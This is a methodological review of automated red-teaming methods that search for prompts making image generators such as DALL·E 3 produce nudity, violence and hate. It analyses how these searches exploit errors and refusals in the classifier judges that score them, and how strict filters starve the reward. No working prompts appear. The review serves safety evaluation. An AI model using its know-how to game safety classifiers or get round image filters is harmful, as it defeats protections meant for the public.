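To check that the criteria don't work only with Gemini, Kharlapenko and colleagues compared its verdicts at 0.7 with those of six other judges. They agreed on 75% to 84% of the images, with GPT-4.1-mini the closest. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the judges also shared mistakes. Measured against the human labels, Gemini made about 113 errors and GPT-4.1-mini about 96. They disagreed on about 93 images, and two yes-or-no judges disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The number of images on which both were wrong is therefore

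$$\frac{113 + 96 - 93}{2} = 58$$

If their errors were independent, the number would be about 19. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 52 shared errors, compared with 21 if the errors were independent. Some of these are probably images with debatable human labels. Still, a search that exploits one judge's mistakes has a good chance of fooling another judge that uses the same criteria, even one from a different company.

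### When the judge refuses

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or failed on 261 of the 582 images, and GPT-4.1 refused 242. Companies train these models to avoid sexual content, which can make them refuse to rate a nude picture. Whoever runs the search has to decide what reward to assign to a refusal.

Qu and colleagues counted refusals as "unsafe", reasoning that the image had triggered the model's internal safeguards. In a one-off measurement, this adds some false positives. If GPT-4.1 had refused harmful and harmless images equally often, about 152 of its 242 refusals would have been false positives.

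In a search, the same rule can take over the reward. If the judge refuses a share $\rho$ of a prompt's images and gives the rest an average score of $\bar s$, and a refusal counts as 1, the average reward is

$$\rho + (1 - \rho)\,\bar s$$

Suppose a refusal by the judge counts as a score of 1. One group of prompts produces harmless medical illustrations, and the judge refuses to score 40% of them and gives the rest 0. These prompts earn an average reward of 0.40. Another group produces real violations 10% of the time, and the judge scores those 0.8 and everything else 0. Those prompts earn an average of 0.08. The prompt writer would learn to request medical illustrations, and would be rewarded only for images the judge never assessed. Because a refusal also earns more than a clear violation scored 0.8, the search would prefer refusals even among prompts that do produce harmful images.

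If refusals count as 0 and the judge is most likely to refuse the most explicit pictures, the search gets no reward for its most serious findings and moves away from them.

Leaving refused images out avoids both problems but makes the results hard to interpret. Kimi K2.5 has the highest F1 in the table, 0.93, but this is based on the 40 images it scored, and its performance on the others is unknown.

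Technical failures matter less if they are unrelated to the image. A request that times out adds random noise, which a search can mostly tolerate. But some failures occur because the provider's filter blocks the image before it reaches the model, and those depend on the image, as refusals do.

The simplest solution is to use a judge that reliably returns a score. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash after pilot checks, partly because it was the most stable option, and it scored all 582 images.

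### How much the human labels can settle

Calibration can only be as good as the labels. Fleiss' kappa among the annotators was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, depending on the target generator. It was 0.24 for hate and 0.34 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury and suicide.

A rough calculation shows what these numbers mean for a judge. If annotators call a share $p$ of the images explicit and their agreement is $\kappa$, then the chance that a second annotator agrees when the first says "explicit" is

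$$p + \kappa\,(1 - p)$$

This calculation treats the labels as yes or no, although the published kappas also count disagreements about "borderline". The result is between 61% and 69% for nudity on DALL·E 3, where $p$ is about 0.28, and 43% for hate, where $p = 0.25$. Gemini's precision was 67% for nudity and 47% for hate.

By this estimate, the majority label matches Gemini's flags about as often as one annotator agrees with another's. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because a majority vote is more stable than one person's opinion and so easier to match. Still, many of Gemini's false alarms are probably images that people also disagree about, and on those images these labels could hardly be used to identify a better judge.

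Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. The annotators had the three labels but no detailed rubric or examples, while Gemini had detailed criteria. Some of its "errors" may be cases in which it applied a rule the annotators had never seen. Kharlapenko and colleagues are withholding the criteria for hate and suicide to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check this for the categories where checking would be most useful.

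A vision-language judge tends to give similar borderline pictures similar scores, whereas people who are unsure about a picture may label it differently each time. If the judge scores one kind of borderline picture at 0.7, a search can exploit that like any other consistent error.

For the main nudity set, the researchers grouped the images by Gemini's own score and deliberately took more from the group that scored 0.7 or higher. This was a sensible use of the annotators' time, since a random sample would contain few violations, but it probably makes Gemini's recall look better than it is. Gemini's precision at 0.7 should be unaffected, because precision depends only on the images above the threshold.

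Suppose a search produces 10,000 images. Gemini scores 500 of them at 0.7 or higher, and 67% of those, or 335, are real violations. Of the other 9,500, 3%, or 285, are violations that Gemini missed. Gemini's true recall is therefore 335 out of 620, or 54%. If people labeled 55 images from the high group and 134 from the rest, the same split as in the DALL·E 3 set, they would find about 37 violations in the first group and 4 in the second. Recall would then appear to be 37 out of 41, or 90%.

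The real distortion may be smaller, since high scores may be more common than in the invented figures. It affects the other classifiers too. Images that Gemini scored low are less likely to be in the sample, so the sample can leave out violations that another classifier might have caught and harmless images that InternVL2 would have wrongly flagged.

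## Replacing the reward and checking success by hand, 2026

Comparing classifiers with human labels shows which ones make mistakes, but not whether a search exploits those mistakes. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested for exploitation more directly. They ran three earlier training methods with the kinds of classifier those methods normally use, then rescored the same images with their calibrated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained again with Gemini as the reward. All of these tests concern nudity.

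The three methods are Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven training, a rebuilt version of FGPI, and RPG-RT. RPG-RT ran against DALL·E 3, and the other two ran against a local test system that combines FLUX.2, an open image generator, with OpenAI's moderation model as a filter.

### The same images, scored twice

| Method | Original classifier | Its count | Gemini's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | Falconsai | 100% | 0% |
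| FGPI-style | Local classifier | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (7%), or 2.9% of images |
| RPG-RT | NudeNet | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images in 990 calls (0.3%) |

The two RPG-RT percentages have different denominators. RPG-RT made 30 attempts for each of 33 prompts, or 990 calls to DALL·E 3. NudeNet's 52% is the share of prompts with at least one flagged image, while Gemini's 0.3% is the share of all calls, or three images. Those three images can come from at most three prompts, so the share of successful prompts fell from 52% to at most 9%. NudeNet must have flagged at least 17 images, one for each successful prompt, so the share of successful calls fell from at least 1.7% to 0.3%. Both falls are large, but smaller than a fall from 52% to 0.3%.

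Cao and colleagues reported a figure of 31.33% for RPG-RT on DALL·E 3. This is a share of images, and works out to 94 of 300 from ten prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues do not report the share of images that NudeNet flagged in their own run, so readers can't tell whether it came close to 31.33%.

FGPI's published success rate on DALL·E 3 is even harder to compare. Xu and colleagues report success in 120 of 140 trials (85.71%) across seven kinds of harm, with up to three rounds of rewriting. The rescored FGPI-style run covers only nudity and uses a different generator, so it doesn't test that rate.

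### False alarms or exploitation?

Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the searches exploited their classifiers. The rescoring supports this well for the curiosity-driven method but less well for the other two, because ordinary false positives can add up to a high success rate over many attempts.

On the human-labelled DALL·E 3 images, NudeNet wrongly flagged 2 of 136 harmless ones, or about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent harmless images is

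$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

About 12 of the 33 prompts would therefore count as successes even if the prompt writer had learned nothing. A false positive rate of 2.4% would account for all 17, and two errors in 136 images are too few to distinguish 1.5% from 2.4%. DALL·E 3 presumably blocked some of the calls, which would leave fewer than 30 images per prompt. Random false positives would then account for fewer of the 17, and exploitation for more.

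The FGPI-style result has a similar problem. Each of the 75 prompts went through five rewrites, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 23% of harmless images would produce a 73% success rate without any learning. The rebuilt FGPI ensemble flagged about half of the harmless images in the non-sexual DALL·E 3 test.

The curiosity-driven result is harder to explain this way. The Falconsai classifier flagged under 2% of the images in *ART*'s test, so it doesn't flag everything. After curiosity-driven training, it flagged every image, but Gemini counted none of them as violations, which is consistent with reward exploitation.

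Part of the gap may come from different definitions, though. "Not safe for work" can include suggestive pictures, while Gemini's criteria reserve high scores for explicit nudity. A prompt writer that learned to ask for lingerie could therefore score 100% on one and 0% on the other without either classifier being wrong. The reward would still be useless to someone looking for explicit nudity.

The filter on the test system makes such a result more likely by removing many of the explicit images, as in the *GenBreak* calculation.

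A count from before training helps distinguish between these explanations. For the FGPI-style method, Gemini classified 2.5% of images as violations before any training and 2.9% after training with the old reward. That training taught the prompt writer almost nothing about producing real violations, though it may also have taught the prompt writer to trigger false alarms.

### Changing only the reward

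Kharlapenko and colleagues then repeated the training with Gemini's score as the reward. The table gives the share of images that Gemini scored at 0.7 or higher.

| Method | Tested on | Original reward | Gemini as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | Local system, lenient filter | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| FGPI-style | Local system, lenient filter | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

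All three rates rose, which suggests that the old rewards had limited the methods. But Gemini supplied both the reward and the measure of success, as Q16 and NudeNet did in *FLIRT*. Some of the gain could come from harmless pictures that Gemini wrongly flagged, and the researchers report no human check of these runs.

Assuming all of Gemini's flags in the original runs were correct, the gains would disappear only if most of its flags in the later runs were wrong. RPG-RT's flagged images rose from 3 to about 17 per 990 calls, so its gain would vanish only if 3 or fewer of the 17 were real violations, a precision of 18% or less. For the FGPI-style method, the break-even precision is 35%. The curiosity-driven method had no flagged images originally, so even one real violation would be an improvement.

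Gemini's precision for nudity on the four well-protected services was between 51% and 68%, comfortably above these break-even points, so at least part of each gain is probably real. The FGPI-style result is the least certain, because it has the highest break-even point and the published calibration results don't cover FLUX.2. Training can also lower a judge's precision, as in the earlier example with two families of prompts.

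### What people confirmed

The human checks cover RISE, the researchers' own search method, which also uses Gemini as its reward. RISE first searches for general instructions that help a language model write successful prompts, then reuses the five best sets of instructions without changing them. A prompt succeeds under the judge if any of its three images scores at least 0.7, while the human count includes only prompts with an image that people confirmed as explicit.

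The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Service | Stage | Judge | People | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 11.84% | 5.16% | 44% |
| DALL·E 3 | Reuse | 24.44% | 13.33% | 55% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 10.28% | 5.72% | 56% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Reuse | 15.80% | 9.47% | 60% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2.32% | 1.52% | 66% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Reuse | 5.06% | 3.27% | 65% |
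| Leonardo.ai | Search | 46.10% | 40.1% | 87% |

On the three well-protected services, people rejected between 34% and 56% of the judge's successes. Even a judge with carefully written criteria can therefore more than double the apparent success rate. On Leonardo.ai, where real violations are common, the judge's count is much closer to the human count.

Some of the rejected successes come from the mistakes Gemini makes on any set of images, or from annotators' disagreement about borderline nudity, rather than from exploitation. If the search were increasingly exploiting Gemini's errors, the share of successes that annotators confirm should fall over time. Between the two stages, that share rose on DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana 2 and barely changed on GPT-Image-2.

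That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is a weak test. The figure for the search stage averages early and late prompts, so drift within that stage would be hard to see. The five sets of instructions were also chosen using Gemini's scores, so any exploitation may have happened before the second stage began.

Comparing these shares with Gemini's precision on the calibration images is of limited use, because precision counts images and the table counts prompts. On DALL·E 3, people confirmed 44% to 55% of successful prompts, while precision was 67%. Suppose five real successes each produce two flagged images, and five false alarms each produce one. Ten of the 15 flagged images are correct, a precision of 67%, but only half of the ten prompts are real successes. Some of the calibration images also came from the researchers' own searches, so precision on them doesn't measure how accurate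 Gemini was before any search.

RISE could be more sensitive to false alarms because it rates a set of instructions by the average of its three best prompts, ignoring the rest. This makes sense when nearly all prompts fail. In smaller trials, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that averaging over all prompts, instead of the best five, cut the success rate from 2.87% to 0.92%. But false alarms also tend to be among the best scores. If ten prompts each produce three harmless images and the judge wrongly flags 2% of such images, there is a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. One false alarm raises only one of the three scores, which limits its effect on the average.

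The human-confirmed rates probably leave out violations that Gemini missed, because people checked what it had flagged. The reuse stage also had a budget of only 1,500 images, or at most 500 prompts, so the 13.33% on DALL·E 3 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The true margin is wider because the prompts come from only five sets of instructions.

RISE's success rates aren't directly comparable to the 1.7% that RPG-RT reached with Gemini as its reward, because RPG-RT's figure is per image and RISE's are per group of three. If RPG-RT's images were independent and grouped in threes, about 5% of the groups would contain a success. RISE's comparable rate, also measured with Gemini, is 24.44%, which is about five times as high, instead of the 14 times given by the unadjusted figures.

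### When there is nothing to reward

A better judge helps only if the search sometimes produces an image worth rewarding. On the local test system, tightening the filter threshold from 0.85 to 0.05 cut the curiosity-driven prompt writer's success rate from 13.0% to 0%. The FGPI-style prompt writer's rate also fell to 0%, even though Gemini had supplied the reward for both. Training them under the strict filter from the start also gave 0%.

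For the FGPI-style method, the researchers collected feedback from 312 starting scenarios at each threshold. Under the lenient filter, 1,444 calls produced 51 images that Gemini counted as violations (3.5%). Under the strict filter, 1,550 calls produced three (0.2%).

If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, 66% of groups of 30 attempts would contain at least one success under the lenient filter, but only 6% under the strict one. In the other 94% of strict-filter groups, near misses may still earn middle scores, but the prompt writer gets no example of what a violation requires.

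A bad reward or a missing one can lead to a success rate of 0%. Replacing the classifier can fix a bad reward, but a missing reward requires either a better starting point or a search that tries a wider range of prompts.

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose a judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. Under a lenient filter, where 3.5% of images are violations, it makes nearly three correct flags for each false one. Under a strict filter, where only 0.2% are, it makes about six false flags for each correct one, so it can become a bad reward.

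Real successes under the strict filter seem rare but possible. RISE succeeded on 4.75% of prompts with that filter, as judged by Gemini and averaged over three runs, though the researchers don't report a human check of that figure. When they replaced RISE's starting instructions with a minimal request and removed the guidelines for improving them, the rate fell to 0.3%, from 3.67% in a comparable run.

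RISE therefore also depends on human input, although it doesn't need successful example prompts. RPG-RT depends more heavily on such examples. The researchers found that its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined pieces of the human-written seeds. When they replaced those seeds with simpler ones, Gemini rated none of RPG-RT's attempts as successful.

Once RISE had collected some successes, the researchers used its scored prompts to train a prompt writer under the strict filter. For one of their own language models, the success rate rose from 3.91% to 6.82% on the local system but fell from 6.19% to 5.35% on DALL·E 3. The model more likely adapted to the local generator and filter than learned mainly to exploit Gemini. Gemini did the scoring on both systems, so some of the gain from exploiting it should have carried over to DALL·E 3. The same training didn't improve the public model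 that RISE normally uses.

The 0% results are also imprecise. The test of the FGPI-style method used 75 prompts with five rewrites each, or about 375 images. No successes in 375 images is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.8%, which is higher than the 0.2% found while collecting the data. The results therefore show that training didn't help much, but not that it made the prompt writer worse.

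### How well the study holds up

The researchers had to rebuild or adapt the methods they criticise, and they describe these reproductions as best efforts. The reproduction of RPG-RT is the most convincing. It used the method's public code and reached 75% against the strong setting of *Safe Latent Diffusion*, compared with a published 77%. The researchers also came within four percentage points of the published results for three other methods on open generators.

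On DALL·E 3, which is better protected, those three methods stopped working. They scored 0% both by their own classifiers and by human review, so the result isn't evidence of reward exploitation.

The FGPI-style reproduction is much weaker. Xu and colleagues say their code and dataset are public, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found nothing usable and wrote their own version. The original model learned from more than 6,000 conversations, while the new version's feedback included only 51 images that Gemini counted as violations. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on open generators without added filters. The low success rate may therefore partly reflect poorer training and a harder target.

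DALL·E 3 may also have changed since Cao and colleagues tested it in 2025, and companies often block prompts once they become known. The ten prompts that produced the 31.33% figure are not public, so the new test used 33 others. These differences weaken any comparison with the published figure, but they don't affect the rescoring, because NudeNet and Gemini scored images from the same run.

A more serious gap is that the three rescored results are Gemini's counts, reported without human-confirmed rates. For RPG-RT, NudeNet recorded a success for 17 prompts with 30 attempts each, so a person would have had to review at most 510 images. At ten seconds per image, that would take less than an hour and a half.

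Members of the research team did the labelling without a detailed rubric, as they had for the calibration images, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which method had produced each image. Generous labelling would have raised RISE's human-confirmed rates, so independent annotators would make those rates more credible. The researchers plan to release their code, test system and criteria for nudity, so others should be able to repeat many of the local experiments. They are withholding the successful prompts and the unsafe images to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't relabel the results from commercial services.

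The researchers also have a possible commercial interest. They work for White Circle, a Paris company that sells automated red teaming and guardrails, according to its *Control AI Safety* page. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's backers include OpenAI's head of developer experience. White Circle could benefit from evidence that rival methods fail and that commercial filters let harmful images through. The link to OpenAI would, if anything, discourage reporting the second finding, since two of the tested services are OpenAI's.

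None of this shows that the results are biased. But White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, raised the general concern when he asked Nolan, "Why would you trust Anthropic to judge Anthropic's model outputs?" The same concern applies to a company that labels the results of its own search.

As of early December 2026, Hong, Cao, Xu and their colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly, and no independent group seems to have repeated the rescoring. The closest independent evidence is the human review by Ma and colleagues, who also found far fewer successes on FLUX than their classifiers had counted.

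Some results support the automated scores. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), replacing NudeNet with a Falconsai classifier changed success rates by only 2 to 16 percentage points across six defences, and two annotators who checked 100 random samples largely agreed with the automated results. The human check is stronger evidence than the classifier swap, because two detectors can share mistakes and a Falconsai classifier gave the 100% success rate that fell to zero with Gemini. The annotators' agreement also fits the pattern on Leonardo.ai, where automated counts are more accurate because real violations are common.

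*FVH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for less obvious harms such as fabricated evidence, reports better results for automated scoring. Three people rated each of 300 generated images. Their average ratings had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with the automated scores and differed from them by an average of 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The raters worked from detailed rubrics, unlike the annotators at White Circle, which may explain some of the close agreement. But the benchmark uses the automated scores to evaluate images, not to guide a search, so the agreement is weak evidence of how reliable the scores would be as a reward.

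## Which harms the available classifiers made searchable

All the searches that Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored targeted nudity, as did much of the earlier work. One likely reason is that a search needs a classifier as its reward signal, and more detectors existed for nudity than for any other harm.

### What each detector covers

Qu and colleagues sorted harmful images into 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E and worked out which categories each detector covers. The table gives each detector's F1 score on real and generated images combined, with a dash where it doesn't cover the category. The last column averages the published scores of all the classifiers that cover the category, including three vision-language models, and gives the number of classifiers in brackets.

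| Category | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion safety checker | LAION detector | Multi-headed | Q16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | – | – | – | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 (5) |
| Sexual | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | – | 0.76 (7) |
| Illegal activity | – | – | – | – | 0.57 | 0.64 (4) |
| Violence | – | – | – | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.60 (5) |
| Political | – | – | – | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.56 (5) |
| Deception | – | – | – | – | 0.65 | 0.54 (4) |
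| Health | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.53 (4) |
| Self-harm | – | – | – | – | 0.48 | 0.50 (4) |
| Harassment | – | – | 0.45 | – | 0.48 | 0.43 (5) |
| Spam | – | – | – | – | – | 0.36 (3) |
| Hate | – | – | – | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.35 (5) |

Four of the five detectors cover sexual content. Q16 is the only one that covers self-harm, deception, illegal activity or health, and none covers spam.

The table's count of nine categories for Q16 is generous. Qu and colleagues decided coverage from each detector's documentation and training data, and Q16's training photographs have broad moral themes. But Q16 gives only a single score, which doesn't show what kind of harm it found. In a search for harassment that used Q16 as its reward, a picture of a wound would score just as highly. Only the multi-headed classifier scores different harms separately.

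The averages also exaggerate how much harder hate is to detect than other harms. F1 depends on the share of harmful images, and only about 16% of the images in the hate category were hateful. Flagging every image in that category would give an F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.57 for the whole benchmark. With the same error rates, Q16's F1 for hate would rise from 0.53 to about 0.71 if 40% of the images were hateful. But 0.53 is the better guide for a search, because most of the images a search produces are harmless.

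### The harms that searches looked for

| System | Harms | Classifier behind the reward or labels |
|---|---|---|
| FLIRT (2023) | Nudity and violence, in the main seed prompts | Q16 and NudeNet |
| Curiosity-driven training (2024) | "Not safe for work" images | Falconsai classifier |
| ART (2024) | Seven kinds | Q16, Falconsai classifier and one other |
| RPG-RT (2025) | Nudity, violence, discrimination, politicians, trademarks | NudeNet for nudity, other detectors for the rest |
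| FGPI (2025) | Seven kinds | Five detectors, including Q16 |
| GenBreak (2025) | Nudity, violence, hate | LlavaGuard and the multi-headed classifier, plus NudeNet for nudity |
| RISE (2026) | Mainly nudity, also violence, self-injury, hate and suicide | Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria |

A search that lists many harms may not look for all of them equally well. ART and FGPI each name seven harms, but in both, a flag from any one detector counts as success, so the easiest harms can fill most of the results. Cao and colleagues included discrimination in RPG-RT, but measured it only by counting faces with darker skin.

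No survey seems to have counted papers on image red teaming by the harm they test. The closest is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which counted safety evaluations of all kinds of generative AI. Most of those evaluations tested text, and no area of harm was well covered across text, images, audio and video.

Research on removing concepts from image generators has also focused on nudity. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that most of the methods it compares were originally tested only on nudity. It adds horror and violence, and counts self-harm as violence because the two look alike. It leaves out hate and extremism because they depend on context and are hard to detect in a standard way, which is unusually direct evidence that the difficulty of detecting a harm can keep it out of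 a study.

More recent work still relies on Q16 for harms other than nudity. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) mainly tests a defence against sexual content, then uses Q16 to measure the other categories. Q16 flagged 1.4% of images with the new defence and 2.2% with its closest rival. In the test by Jin and colleagues, Q16 flagged 6.4% of harmless images, so false positives alone could account for the 0.8-point gap.

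The supply of detectors is only one possible explanation. Companies wanted to filter pornography long before image generators existed, so the same concern may have produced both the detectors and the research. Researchers also tend to test what earlier papers tested so that they can compare results.

### Three classifiers, three winners

The choice of classifier can also determine which method looks best. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. They took 250 prompts each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They then used language models to generate 27,650 new prompts from these examples and a list of approaches that contestants had taken.

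For comparison, the researchers also made prompts with only the examples or only the list. They ran the prompts through five image generators and measured the share of images that each of three detectors flagged.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion safety checker | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written originals | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Examples only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| List only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
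| Examples and list | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

By NudeNet's count the list-only prompts win, by the safety checker's the combined method wins, and by Q16's the human originals win. (The paper's text says the list-only prompts did worst on both Q16 and the safety checker, but its table gives the combined method a lower rate on Q16.)

Going from the list-only prompts to the combined method cut NudeNet's rate by 40% but multiplied the safety checker's by 24. Both classifiers are meant to detect sexual content, so at least one of them must be responding to something other than nudity.

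The results by category point the same way:

| Aim of the original prompt | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion safety checker | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35.6% | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| Bias | 31.1% | 40.7% | 6.4% |
| Hate | 31.2% | 27.4% | 13.5% |
| Violence | 25.5% | 37.6% | 20.5% |

NudeNet flagged images from the bias prompts almost as often as images from the sexual prompts, and the safety checker flagged the bias images slightly more often than the sexual ones. Perhaps many of the bias prompts also led to nudity. NudeNet's labels could be another reason, since counting exposed bellies and armpits would flag people in ordinary summer clothes. Q16's results make more sense, since it flagged images from the violence prompts most often, followed by those from the hate prompts.

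None of the three detectors can recognise bias. About a quarter of the expanded prompts came from bias examples, and their images counted as successes only if they also looked sexual or morally negative. A prompt that produced an insulting stereotype of a fully dressed person would usually have counted as a failure.

Quaye and colleagues conclude that the combined method is the most consistent of the four. But similar rates across detectors aren't obviously a strength when the detectors are supposed to measure different things.

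In a second example, from Ma and colleagues, FLIRT has a higher success rate than ART on Stable Diffusion 3.5 when measured with Gemma (50.1% to 45.1%) or LlavaGuard (43.4% to 34.4%). With Google's SafeSearch, ART leads by 1.6% to 1.3%. That gap is small and may be due to chance, but a paper that used only SafeSearch would have reported ART as the winner.

### A broader set of prompts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based the categories in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* on companies' usage policies instead of on existing detectors. They derived 14 kinds of risky image, including logos, copyrighted cartoon characters and political figures, from the policies of four image generators and three technology companies. I2P has seven categories and the *Unsafe Diffusion* prompts have five. People checked all 6,432 prompts in the new set.

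The researchers used the prompts to test several filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one risky image got past the filter. These are some of the results for the LAION detector and Q16:

| Kind of image | No filter | LAION detector | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 17.2% | 83.4% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 81.6% | 36.5% |
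| Blood | 67.6% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Drugs | 74.1% | 72.6% | 24.7% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 91.2% | 75.7% |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |

The two detectors complement each other as filters for pornography and violence, but neither catches much copyrighted content. A search that used both as rewards could learn to produce nudity or blood, but would get almost no reward for copying a cartoon character, even though the generator did so for more than four in five of the prompts.

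Zhang and colleagues measured success with a small vision-language model. For each prompt, they told the model which risky elements people had found in that prompt's images. It was right 91.8% of the time. This works well for a fixed set of prompts, but a search keeps generating new ones that nobody has annotated.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* has 14 categories, but none specifically for hate, self-harm or deception. Some categories are so broad that a cartoon portrait of Donald Trump or a recognisable picture of Elsa from the film *Frozen* counts as risky. A 91% success rate for political figures therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the prompts produced images most people would call harmful.

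The results also suggest that developers have concentrated on suppressing pornography. PixArt-alpha, an open generator, produced explicit pornography for 20.8% of the relevant prompts, compared with 92.8% for weapons and conflict and 91.2% for blood. Zhang and colleagues think its developers suppressed pornography deliberately. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 show a similar but smaller difference.

### Is nudity where generators are weakest?

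If researchers chose harms according to where generators fail most, nudity should have the highest success rates. Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran RISE on four other harms, which allows a rough comparison. The nudity rates below come from the stage in which RISE reuses its best instructions.

| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
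| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

On GPT-Image-2, the other four harms all have higher rates than nudity. On Nano Banana 2, self-injury has five times the rate of nudity, and suicide is the only harm with a lower rate than nudity, though only slightly. The pattern is nearly the opposite on DALL·E 3, where self-injury is the hardest harm to produce and only hate is easier to produce than nudity.

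These figures don't all measure the same thing. People confirmed the nudity rates and the 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3. For the rest, the researchers multiplied the judge's success rate by its precision on a sample of human-labelled images. On Nano Banana 2, Gemini classified 50.5% of the self-injury prompts as successful with 93% precision, which gives 47.0%.

This mixes two units, because the success rate counts prompts while precision counts images. Nudity offers a way to test the shortcut, since both kinds of figure are available:

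| Service | Judge's rate | Precision | Estimate | Human-confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 67% | 16.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 56% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 68% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

The estimates are too close for the shortcut to explain a fivefold gap. Self-injury on Nano Banana 2 would be no easier than nudity only if fewer than one in five of the successes Gemini flagged were real. Gemini also missed 42% of the self-injury images in the human-labelled sample, so the true rate may be higher than 47%.

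Other differences are harder to correct for. The searches for hate and suicide were shorter than those for nudity. Their precision figures for the two newer services are based on 30 flagged images per search, all labelled by one person. A different language model wrote the prompts for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, because the usual one found too few violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that the criteria for the other harms are less strict than those for nudity, which would make success easier.

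Even so, the rates for hate on GPT-Image-2 and self-injury on Nano Banana 2 are so far above those for nudity that these problems probably don't explain the whole difference. Research has not concentrated on the harms where these two services are weaker. The research may even have helped create this pattern, if companies worked hardest on the harm that outsiders tested most, but these results can't show that.

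### The case for nudity as a benchmark

Kharlapenko and colleagues give three reasons for comparing methods on nudity. All the services they tested ban it. Their annotators agreed on it more often than on the other harms. It is also hard enough to produce that the comparison can distinguish good search methods from bad ones, whereas Gemini classified 70% of RISE's hate prompts on DALL·E 3 as successful.

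The last reason is sound for comparing search methods. But a company that wants to know where its product fails needs to find the harms that are easy to produce, because it should fix those first.

Agreement between annotators depends partly on how researchers ask for labels. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had eight people rate 1,500 generated images for five kinds of harm. Fleiss' kappa was 0.85 for sexual content and for violence, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate. All five scores were above the 0.46 to 0.57 that White Circle's annotators reached for nudity.

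White Circle gave its annotators almost no guidance, while Giakoumoglou and colleagues described each level of severity. Their images were probably also easier to rate. They came from open generators with the external filters switched off, and every image was rated for every harm, so many ratings were obvious, such as "no self-harm" for an ordinary news scene. White Circle deliberately chose more borderline images. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers could use violence and self-harm as benchmarks if they wrote better instructions, but that hate and stereotypes would remain harder.

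Visual similarity between harms is also a problem. In the same study, people rated 72% of the images made from self-harm prompts as violent but only 35% as showing self-harm. A violence classifier could reward most of these images without indicating whether the injuries looked self-inflicted.

### Harms that one image cannot settle

For some harms, even a perfect description of the picture isn't enough to decide whether it is harmful.

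The available classifiers alone can't identify sexual images of real people made without their consent. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread widely online. NudeNet could flag such pictures for nudity, but it would give the same score to a similar picture of someone who doesn't exist. A judge might recognise a famous singer, but it wouldn't recognise a private person, and it can't tell from an image whether the person consented. To search for this harm, a tester would need reference photographs to check the likeness and a separate source of information about consent.

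Whether an image is deceptive depends on whether what it shows is true. An honest illustration of a bank statement can be identical to a forgery, though the prompt sometimes makes clear which it is. On *FVH-Bench*, a benchmark of images that look harmless but could help someone deceive or injure people, the moderation model Llama Guard 4 recognised 14.6% of the harmful images when given only the image and 43.0% when also given the prompt.

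An insulting caricature is visible in a single image, and people can label it fairly consistently. Other stereotypes appear only across many images. One picture of a male doctor is harmless, but a generator that almost never shows a female doctor is biased. Quaye and colleagues report that a generator given the prompt "Friday Prayers" showed only Muslims, which they consider a harmful stereotype because other faiths also hold services on Fridays. Others may disagree, since the phrase usually refers to the Muslim prayer, so even a large sample of images doesn't settle what the right mix would be.

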